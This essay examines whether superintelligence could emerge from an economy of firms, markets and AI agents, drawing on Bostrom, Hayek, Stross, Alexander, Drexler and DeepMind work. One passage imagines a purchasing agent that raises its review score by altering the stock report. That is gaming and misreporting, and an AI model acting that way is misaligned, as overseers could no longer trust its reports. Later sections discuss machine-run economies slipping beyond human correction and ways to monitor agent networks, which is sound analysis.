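# Could superintelligence emerge from the economy, and could its goals be predicted?

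## What superintelligence is, and why an economy might produce it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of the writing on the subject describes a single computer program in a single laboratory, but another line of thought starts from the economy. Markets and firms already do things that nobody inside them could do alone or even fully understand. A superintelligence might similarly emerge from the interactions of many minds as AI systems take over more of those interactions.

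The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost all fields, and it counts social skills and wisdom among these as well as scientific creativity. Both definitions require breadth, so a program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify. Neither requires a particular kind of machine, and the 1997 paper explicitly leaves the implementation open, so a network of firms or programs can be a candidate.

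### Speed, collective and quality

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, like a bookkeeper who could close a company's yearly accounts in a few minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. A national census is a weak everyday version, in which thousands of clerks finish in months a count that would take one clerk more than a lifetime. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, however long they take, just as no number of dogs could work out a bus timetable in any number of years.

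An economy, if it belongs anywhere on this list, belongs under the collective form, which has known weaknesses. The task must split into parts that different members can do at once, and the members must spend effort sharing what they find. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find the answer in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Organisations also tend to be slower than the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief in seconds, but the retailer's managers took months or years to work out its procedures for dealing with theft.

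These weaknesses may matter less than they seem, because each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A large enough collective of researchers, human or artificial, might design a mind of higher quality than any of its members. So the economic and laboratory routes need not exclude each other, and an economy could itself produce the single program.

### How high the bar stands

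*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much more demanding threshold. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. On virtually all tasks, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be perhaps ten or more times faster, taking a year or less to do what takes the experts a decade.

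The comparison is with experts equipped as in 2010 because better tools let people do more, so a comparison with "humans" would set a higher bar every year. Without a fixed date, a group of experts could eventually meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem, and no machine could ever count as superhuman.

Genewein and colleagues also consider another test, called "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They think this could set the bar much higher, since people working with a strong AI might keep contributing something for a long time. They decline to use the test partly because its name is misleading, since even a system that gained nothing from human thinking would need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

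The choice among these thresholds settles part of the dispute about the economy before anyone looks at evidence. A large aircraft manufacturer outperforms the best single human brain, at least in its own line of business, because no engineer could design, certify and build an airliner alone. But it has little chance of meeting the DeepMind threshold, which requires a system to beat roughly what a large corporation can do. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also excludes the company. As EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives it, the system's performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system", and the company is itself a current cognitive system. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accordingly allows that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense".

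Bostrom acknowledges that the baseline is a choice. He sets it at the early twenty-first century and grants that, measured against the Pleistocene, today's human societies might already approach superintelligence. One can fairly object that a threshold cannot mark anything important if it shifts with the era and with the kind of thing being tested. If something special happens when a machine reaches a certain level, we would expect the same when a company reaches it. The best reply is that the danger and the promise both depend on whether a system can outdo everyone else alive at the time, including all their firms and governments, which no existing company comes close to doing.

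This reply seems right, but it doesn't make the lower thresholds useless, because intelligence comes in degrees. Genewein and colleagues rely on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler tasks. That scale has no natural point at which superintelligence begins. They accept that a system with only expert-level ability in a broad range of fields would arguably count as a lesser form of superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree about every capability of a future economy and still give dates years apart for when it became superintelligent.

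### Prices and scattered knowledge

The idea that an economy computes goes back to an argument about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the problem an economy has to solve is how to use knowledge that no single mind has in full. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, it could work out the best use of resources by logic alone. But much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot and quickly goes out of date. They can't simply send it to a planning board as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in the details that matter.

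Hayek gives the example of tin, which becomes scarcer and more expensive when a source fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for it. To extend his example, suppose a cannery owner on another continent sees the higher price and moves some of her products into glass jars. She doesn't know whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started using tin, and she doesn't need to. The glassworks now has more orders than it can fill, so glass becomes more expensive, and a brewer who had planned to switch from barrels to bottles puts it off. The brewer has responded to an event in the tin trade without thinking about tin. Meanwhile, the owner of a poor seam of tin ore can now mine it at a profit. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made from any of them.

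At the end, tin has moved towards the uses where people need it most. Hayek claims that one mind might have reached the same result if it had held all the scattered information. The whole acts as one market, he writes, "not because any of its members survey the whole field", but because their small fields of vision overlap. He adds that even a single planner who knew everything would not rework the entire plan after each small change. The planner would give every scarce resource a number for its importance to the whole plan, then adjust by those numbers. Prices are numbers of this kind, which makes the market still more like a calculating machine, and buyers and sellers arrive at them without a planner.

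Hayek acknowledged that the price system is imperfect. It works less well as prices become rigid, its adjustments are probably never complete, and what he calls a marvel is only that tens of thousands of people move "in the right direction". Two other limits are relevant to superintelligence. First, the price system is narrow. It solves a very large allocation problem, but people prove the theorems and design the vaccines, and prices help steer them to that work. Second, the price system has no purposes of its own. In Hayek's account, the economy serves ends that come from the people in the market and "whose relative importance only these individuals know".

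Both limits could change if the participants were machines. Genewein and colleagues describe economies in which auctions and price signals coordinate vast numbers of AGI-level systems, and they list this kind of group as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models trained on more data, new kinds of algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In an economy of AGI-level systems, the traders would also be the inventors, and their owners could copy them at will, so the participants might supply the breadth that prices lack. This is a conjecture, and Genewein and colleagues say that emergence in systems of many agents is poorly understood.

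They also give a reason to doubt that prices would remain the main means of coordination. Human organisations need long chains of command partly because people can exchange so little information with one another. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. If AI systems can share in full the information that a price compresses into one number, some of Hayek's case against central planning weakens, and a collective of AIs might look more like one enormous firm than a market. It is hard to judge how much his case weakens, because the knowledge would still start out scattered and go out of date.

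### Agents and their goals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own. Suppose the cannery owner installs one to run her purchasing. It tracks the price of tin, writes to suppliers, compares their offers and places orders, and she checks on it once a week. When many agents trade with and delegate work to one another, they form an agent economy.

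A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to reach something else. ("Wants" is shorthand for what the agent's choices steer towards, and implies nothing about feelings.) Suppose the purchasing agent's final goal is to keep the production line supplied with packaging at the lowest cost. Its instrumental goals will then include keeping a good credit record with the suppliers, forecasting the tin price and keeping its access to the company's bank account. If free cans arrived every morning for ever, the agent would no longer have a use for any of these instrumental goals, but its final goal would be the same.

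The distinction matters because an observer usually sees the instrumental goals first. Imagine a second agent in the same office whose final goal is a high score on the owner's weekly review. It too will court suppliers and forecast prices, since well-stocked shelves earn good reviews, and for months its orders might match the first agent's exactly. Their behavior will differ only when the second agent gets the chance to raise its score without buying any packaging, for instance by altering the stock report. An observer can predict fairly safely that either agent will guard its access to the bank account, but not what each would do with far more power, because that depends on a difference in final goals that their orders haven't revealed.

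An economy might have no final goal of its own, only the many goals of the agents in it, as in Hayek's picture. Or it might behave like a group agent, an organisation with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of its members. Predicting the goals of a superintelligent economy would require first deciding which of these it would be.

### Gradual and sudden

Writers on superintelligence also disagree about how long the transition from AGI would take. In an essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom contrasted an "abrupt and singular" transition with a "more gradual and multi-polar" one. In the abrupt case, a machine designs a smarter version of itself, the new version does the same but faster, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Genewein and colleagues draw the contrast more loosely, between explosive change "over months" and slow shifts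 over decades. "Sudden" therefore means months or less, and "gradual" means a decade or more. People use either word for a transition of several years.

Bostrom's phrases combine the pace of the transition with whether a single system ends up ahead or many rise together, but one doesn't determine the other. A slow transition could still end with one firm in control of everything, and thousands of agents competing at once could drive a fast one.

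Gradual progress can still be fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms make each unit of computation go about three times as far. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. How much this would improve AI's abilities is uncertain. If each tenfold increase adds the same modest step in ability, ability would rise by ten steps in a decade. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it would also increase ten-billion-fold. They consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible, without counting any further speedup from AI that improves AI.

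The dispute over an economic origin for superintelligence is about three questions. Could a superintelligence arise from an economy, or would the decisive step happen inside a laboratory? Could anyone predict its goals, given that it might have no single designer and perhaps no single will? Would it trade with people, take what they have, or do without them?

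## The view that markets and corporations are already superintelligent

Some writers think superintelligence has long existed. "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures," Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025. He applies the word to these institutions because they can do things that people can't do on their own, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. A carmaker can't teach every line worker everything about building a car, but workers who were taught a few well-chosen facts about the whole process were better able to improve their own step.

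Weyl explains how such systems work in terms of common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they can't act on it together until a child laughs out loud. Weyl thinks censorship and polarising social media destroy common knowledge, so on his view a society can also become less intelligent.

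A similar case for markets uses output as the measure of intelligence. People who trade produce far more than they would working alone. World output has also grown roughly exponentially for a long time, so the system seems to improve itself. No participant understands the whole system, as in Hayek's example of the buyers and sellers of tin.

Two science-fiction writers put forward a darker version in December 2017. In a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the novelist Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dates the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it survives the replacement of any employee, including its chief executive. Every company needs revenue, whatever it sells, and Stross compares this need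 to a mammal's need to breathe.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wonders how a machine could be so clever and never stop to ask whether this was a good idea. He calls the missing ability insight, and he thinks corporations already lack it. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Boing Boing (2017) endorsed both writers' comparison. Both argue that companies are powerful and pursue growth regardless of what else people value, though neither claims that companies are brilliant.

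In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a related comparison, but they start with AI and work back to institutions. They class large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. An election result, like one of Hayek's prices, is a summary that loses most of the detail but lets millions of people coordinate. A large model summarises written culture in a similar way, so a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. However, they deny that any of these technologies is an intelligent agent. They argue that people perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and invent new goals, while the technologies pass on and organise what people come up with.

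### The argument in steps

With the different versions put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, whatever a system consists of.
2. Corporations, markets and states solve problems that no individual could solve.
3. They do so across nearly the whole range of intellectual work, and not only in a few fields.
4. They pursue goals of their own, which can differ from the goals of the people in them.

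If all of this is true, the world already contains superintelligent agents, and people have centuries of experience living with them. Almost everyone accepts that organisations can do things that individuals can't, but people disagree about how large this advantage is and whether organisations have goals.

Weyl avoids part of the dispute because he uses a different test of intelligence. In a discussion after his talk, he said that whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic matters more than whether it completes a task as a human would. A well-run parish might pass this test, but that would tell us little about whether it could reason better than a physicist.

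### How far a group exceeds its members

Organisations need work that can be split into parts, and they react slowly. They are also limited in how deeply they can think. AISafety.info points out that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, which Einstein found.

The ten thousand physicists can't divide a single deep idea among themselves, but a group can collect many ideas and keep the best. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of ideas score between 90 and 110. If ten people each suggest one idea, the best will score about 115 on average. With a hundred people, the best will average about 125, and adding nine hundred more raises that to only about 132.

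Even this overstates what a group can do, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that whoever chooses can recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. A committee of Go experts would probably have voted that move down if one of its members had suggested it.

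Chess is a harder case, since large crowds have played against champions. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played one game over the internet against a team called the World, which anyone could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters on the team and participants from more than 75 countries. The team had 24 hours to vote on each move, with advice from four teenage experts. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, when 51 percent of the team's voters chose to resign.

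Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, sees the game as evidence for collective intelligence, even though the World lost. Kasparov said that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance swung decisively his way only after move 51. He also said that he had put more energy into this game than into any other, even though he could read much of the World's planning on a public forum. None of the World's advisers was as strong as he was.

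Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players and arranged them in a public tree of moves and countermoves. Between moves 10 and 50, the World always played what she recommended. An earlier crowd that coordinated differently had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

A chess player named Steven, replying under Nielsen's essay, was less impressed. A game with a day for each move removes much of a champion's advantage, because everyone can consult books and try out moves on a real board. He estimated that Krush was only 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, while he himself was more than 1,100 points above the typical American tournament player. In his view a few experts did the work, and the crowd helped mainly by following them. The weaker voters could do little harm because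 they scattered their votes over many bad moves. (On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for moves that the rules don't allow.)

Steven is probably right about who did the work. But he also thinks three grandmasters analysing together would be favourites against Kasparov at this pace, though each would be clearly weaker than him. So he and Nielsen both accept that a group can play better than its best member, but they disagree about whether it takes three people or fifty thousand.

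Later games suggest that the gain is limited, though they don't settle the question. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, checkmated a crowd of around 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 some 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw over about six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). This crowd had expert help too, and *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) credits "the World team and its mentor advisors" with solid, accurate play. Carlsen said the World had played "very, very sound chess" but perhaps not the most enterprising moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Voting may be better at removing blunders than at finding brilliant moves. The boldest idea of the 1999 game, a new move on turn 10, came from Krush herself.

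Unlike a voting crowd, a company could hire the world's best player and have everyone else keep quiet, but it would then play only as well as that player. So the claim that organisations outperform individuals across nearly all intellectual work seems false. Their advantage is enormous where work can be divided, moderate where people can pool and check ideas, and negligible where the task needs speed or one person's insight.

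### How a firm can disagree with its members

A system can have goals without being especially clever, so whether organisations have goals is a separate question. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations really are group agents. They use a puzzle known as the discursive dilemma to argue that a firm's "beliefs" are more than a summary of what its members believe.

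Suppose the cannery now has a board of three directors. They all agree that the company should build a second plant if, and only if, demand will last and the bank will offer a cheap loan. Their opinions are as follows:

| Director | Will demand last? | Will the loan be cheap? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lindqvist | Yes | No | No |
| Reyes | No | Yes | No |
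| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. Most directors believe that demand will last, most believe that the loan will be cheap, and most believe that the company should build if and only if both are true, yet most vote against building. A board that has to explain its decision to a bank can't leave this contradiction unresolved. One solution is to vote only on the two conditions and build if both pass. The board will then decide to build, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If there were a third condition and each director doubted a different one, the board would decide to build even though all three directors thought it shouldn't.

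List and Pettit proved that this is a general problem. Suppose a voting rule accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, purely by the votes on that question. Such a rule can't guarantee consistent answers when the questions are logically connected, as the board's are. To be consistent, a group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, which in practice often means holding views its members don't. An outsider would need to know the board's voting rule as well as the directors' opinions to predict the cannery's decision.

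A company can also have aims of its own. Its board can commit it to a ten percent return that no director cares about for its own sake, and then hire, pay and dismiss managers according to whether they achieve it. That return is a goal in the ordinary sense, and it can outlast everyone who voted for it. But companies rarely have only one goal. Stross himself says that they have several agendas at once, including their official purpose, profit, expansion into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge. So a firm seems to be an agent with real but somewhat muddled goals.

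### Whether a market has goals

A market has no board, and nobody has to defend its results to a bank, so it lacks the pressure that pushes a firm towards consistency. In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a market need not act as if it had goals, even though the people in it have them.

For example, Ines and Tom go shopping on two days with 12 coins each. Ines always buys six apples first and spends the rest on bread. Tom always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on apples.

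On Monday an apple costs two coins and a loaf costs one. Ines spends everything on six apples, while Tom buys six loaves and three apples. Together they take home nine apples and six loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, so Ines buys six apples and three loaves, and Tom buys only six loaves. Together they take home six apples and nine loaves.

Each of them has fixed tastes. But suppose we saw only their combined purchases and mistook the pair for a single shopper with 24 coins. On each day, this shopper could have bought the other day's basket for 21 coins, but did not. No shopper with fixed tastes who preferred more food to less would do this, so the pair as a whole can't be said to prefer anything.

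The theorem covers whole economies in which people trade goods they already own. Economists describe such an economy by its excess demand, which is how much more of each good people want to buy than to sell at given prices. If the traders are rational in the standard textbook sense, total excess demand changes without sudden jumps as prices change, and it stays the same if every price doubles. Its value across all goods also adds up to zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

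Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that the traders' rationality guarantees almost nothing else. For any pattern of excess demand that meets these three conditions, however strange, some population of rational traders would produce it, leaving aside prices close to zero. Such a market can have several sets of prices at which supply meets demand, and it need not rank outcomes as a rational agent does.

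The theorem shows only what can happen, and some populations do add up to one rational shopper. This happens, for instance, if everyone would spend an extra coin in the same way, and a real economy might be closer to that case than to Ines and Tom. The theorem also doesn't show that markets are unintelligent, since they can still move tin to where people need it most. But it does mean that we can't conclude that a market has a goal just because everyone in it has goals. Writers who claim that the whole system has a direction, such as the philosopher Nick Land, who ascribes one to capital, need another argument.

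Farrell and colleagues therefore seem right that markets are not agents, though it is natural to talk as if they were. They are less convincing when they group companies with markets, because a company has a procedure for forming aims and correcting itself. Their view of AI has a similar limit. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their claim fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits the cannery's purchasing agent, which pursues a target for weeks and places orders by itself.

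### Whether the view is reassuring

Some people who accept the comparison find it comforting, while others draw the opposite conclusion. The first group argues that markets are powerful, self-improving, hard to steer and not fully understood by anyone, yet people have lived with them for centuries and become much richer. These properties therefore can't be enough on their own to cause a catastrophe. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that another system with the same properties would be safe.

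Stross thinks the damage is already under way. He describes the makers of cars, fuel, roads and insurance as a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He grants that regulation gave us seat belts and crumple zones, but argues that regulators often come from the industries they regulate and that the law is slow. For example, the European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors. He expects the law to do even worse against software that changes faster than companies do.

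Chiang also worries about companies, but he concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI reveals more about technologists than about AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that a likeness between two things can't show that one of them will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes this as proof that we will never build one. Some commenters replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is fair to most of his essay, but he also says that the doomsayers' fears needn't reflect a real threat, and the comparison with companies doesn't support that claim. If anything, a society that struggles to control companies has more reason to worry about AI that pursues its goals much faster.

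Weyl thinks the danger comes from separating AI from people. He argues that a system cut off from human institutions lacks the feedback that would keep it stable and is also less useful. He proposes building AI into the ways people already cooperate, and points to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people where opposing camps agree.

Much of this disagreement is about why existing institutions have been tolerable. Companies react slowly enough for governments to catch up with them, at least sometimes. They need employees, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. Their lifespans are also limited, and Stross puts the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index at under 20 years, down from 60 in the 1950s. If these are the reasons, the record is evidence about organisations made up of people, and is much less reassuring about organisations that replace them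 with machines.

The people in a corporation restrain it only imperfectly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of Facebook, where all the staff know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A company run by AI agents might not have even the occasional employee who objects, and it could react in seconds.

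## The view that the economy becomes superintelligent by degrees

A company can replace its people one role at a time. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a maker of electric-car batteries that does this. Before the replacements begin, its inventor believes technology can improve humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but it depends on many people who want something else.

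### Labour, management and investment

The company first automates its labour, replacing the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs and the workers with robots. Then a program that runs businesses better than the chief executive takes over his job. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the customers change too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

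Every step makes sense for a company seeking more profit, so nobody has to intend the result. If the same thing happened everywhere, machine-run banks would lend to machine-run firms that sell to one another. Such an economy could open mines, build railways and keep growing, even if no person wanted anything it made.

In 2016 Alexander could point to early signs of each stage. Factories already used robots. The DAO, a leaderless investment fund, allocated money by its members' votes, and other groups were trying to pick investments with machine learning. A programmer might combine a leaderless fund with machine learning to make one that takes in money and pays back more, with no person involved. Human fund managers keep part of the gains, so an automated fund that kept nothing could beat them even if its investments were no better.

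In this scenario, the programs that run the companies keep improving, presumably because better ones earn more, until "we might as well think of them as superintelligent AIs", even though nobody set out to build one.

### Whether such an economy needs customers

Alexander doubts parts of the story himself, because somebody has to want the batteries. The first companies must sell to people, since there is nobody else to sell to. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, but each of them still serves human demand at some remove. Ownership works similarly. People put up the money for the first company, so however many funds own one another, there should be people at the end of the chain. (He adds, in brackets, "is this right?")

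A closed loop would be an exception. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, with each accepting the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes ten tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for twelve before it wears out. Every five robots would then produce enough steel for six new ones, and the two companies could grow without any other customer until the ore ran out. But nobody has a reason to finance such a loop, so he thinks it could form only by accident. Small accidents of this kind do happen, as when two bidding programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

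Human demand could also become distorted as it passes from company to company. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each layer slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine might end up doing something nobody wants. How far it strays depends on whether the errors add up. Suppose each layer aims one degree away from what the next layer wants. If all the errors go the same way, the mine is 100 degrees off and works slightly against what people want. If they go left or right at random, most of them cancel, and the mine is typically only about ten degrees off. So the argument needs a reason to expect the errors to go the same way. Competition might provide one, since every layer has to make money.

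A reader named Graeme, commenting on the essay, thought consumers would be much harder to replace than workers. He said that even if automation made nearly everyone obsolete, a few million very rich owners would remain, and the economy could change only as fast as people put machines in charge. He thought this limit would give people chances to choose something else.

Alexander is less confident that people could change course. He gives the example of a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a small reward to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to destroy the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. The example probably overstates how hard the company would be to regulate, since cars and drivers are easy to find. A company that sold only software would be a better example.

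The essay therefore describes a plausible path to an economy that machines run, but makes a weaker case for one that serves nobody. An economy could still become superintelligent while people remained its customers.

### Many services and no single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls his version of this idea comprehensive AI services. A service typically performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, and then stops. A translation system might improve if it had more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but it would still only translate. Drexler expects developers to build services for more and more tasks. Together, these services could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent without forming such an agent.

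To explain how narrow services could cover everything, he pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. When a request arrives, the system looks for the closest service. If the request falls into a gap between the tiles, the system sends it to a service that builds new services, which takes longer and costs more. If that fails, the system turns to a still more expensive service that does AI research. Suppose a brewer wants a program that can judge a hop harvest from photographs, and none exists. She might have to wait a week for it, but the next brewer could use it immediately.

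AI research also consists of tasks, so AI can take them over one by one, and automating each task speeds up the rest. Drexler's version is therefore gradual but could still be fast. The improvement would come from many tools and development teams, rather than from one program that keeps rewriting itself, as in the usual picture of recursive self-improvement.

He argues that there is little reason to build that program. Buyers want a spacecraft design or a proof, and an agent with its own open-ended goals wouldn't produce a better one. But some buyers want something less specific. The cannery owner might like an agent that she can tell to make money by any legal means and then ignore, and she would pay more for one that needed less supervision. Drexler himself thinks that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it.

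His case for specialisation starts with human organisations. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers, accountants and salespeople, and would gain little by merging their daily work into one job. He also cites a translation system in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts began with the same design and specialised on their own during training. But they trained together inside one system, so the example supports specialisation but not a market of separate specialists. Language models have since weakened his case further, because a single model can translate, write code and summarise contracts.

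### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. It is an earlier stage than superintelligence, since the network as a whole would only be about as capable as a person.

They describe how four agents could write a financial report. One agent plans the work and assigns it, another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results. In the example, none of the four could write the report alone, but it is already a little dated because a single general agent with the same tools can do all four jobs. A stronger example would involve skills or data that no single developer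 has.

The argument for many agents is mainly about cost. A leading model can do almost any office task, but smaller, cheaper models can do most of them. Suppose the cannery owner has a thousand invoices to process. The best model costs 50 cents per invoice, while a small specialised model costs one cent and can handle 950 of them. Sending every invoice to the best model would cost $500. Sending it only the 50 difficult ones, and the rest to the small model, would cost $34.50, as long as a program can reliably tell which ones are difficult. If millions of buyers make the same choice, they will pay for many cheap models and for programs that send each task to the right one.

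But a general model could be cheap too. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, the same 50-cent invoice would cost less than a cent after three years. The owner might then do just as well with an old general model, and the saving from using specialists would no longer support an economy of them. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper. That seems right for tasks repeated millions of times, but for a rare task the saving might not cover the cost of building the specialist.

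Agents also need a way to find and understand one another. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol is a standard for passing work between agents. If 20 agents each need to use the same 30 tools, engineers may have to build 600 separate connections without a standard. With one, they need only 50 adapters, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

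### How slow adoption could end in a jump

New technology often spreads slowly because companies have to reorganise around it. Tomašev and colleagues cite electricity and computers, where firms spent heavily on reorganisation and measured productivity fell before it rose. The network of agents will stay sparse as long as it is expensive to fit them into a business. If standards make this almost free, the network could become dense very quickly. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

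A jump could also come from better coordination alone. Suppose thousands of agents can between them do nearly every part of planning a clinical trial, but no program can divide up the work and choose the right agent for each part. If someone releases a program that can do this, called an orchestrator, the network may suddenly be able to plan trials, even though none of the agents has improved. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might not even need an orchestrator if agents could look up one another's skills and buy the ones they lack.

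This kind of jump is limited because an orchestrator mostly combines existing abilities. If no agent can tell whether a side effect is serious, dividing the work better won't help much. The network could hire a doctor to judge the side effects. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if people did only narrow jobs while the agents chose the objectives.

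The jump might be hard to notice. A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody owns the whole network or knows which combination of agents to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

### An economy inside the economy

Agents could also put prices on things that people rarely trade because haggling over them takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose two travellers want the same hotel room on the same night. One cares most about being near the beach, while the other would accept any hotel near a train station. Their assistants could settle the matter in a fraction of a second, with one giving up the room for a small payment that it could spend on something its user cares about more. In Hayek's terms, agents would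 bring more scattered knowledge into the price system.

This example comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely money, goods and problems can pass between them and the human economy. A laboratory could design a sealed market in which agents trade with play money, or open it slightly, for instance by letting agents convert that money into dollars under supervision. A spontaneous economy might also be partly sealed if people and agents found it difficult to do business with each other.

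The cannery's purchasing agent belongs to the spontaneous and open kind. Nobody designed a market for it, and it spends money from the company's bank account. If most agents are like this, they are part of the human economy rather than a separate one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect this outcome unless people deliberately change course. No single company can prevent it, because a retailer that kept its agents in a sealed market would lose business to one that didn't. A completely sealed economy would also be useless to everyone outside it.

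The choice affects how far problems can spread. In 2010 automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash", a sudden, severe fall in American share prices. A similar crash in a sealed agent market would destroy only play money, while in an open one it could bankrupt the cannery. Unequal access to AI would also matter more in an open economy. Early studies found that more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and small advantages could add up over thousands of negotiations a day.

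### Savings that pay for more agents

Tomašev and colleagues explain how a network could reach roughly human ability. Genewein and colleagues start at that point and ask how a group of AGI-level agents could go further. The group could be a market or something much more centralised, such as an automated corporation whose staff are all copies of one agent. In either case, they expect the group's abilities to depend on the number of agents, how much the agents interact and how much computing power they have.

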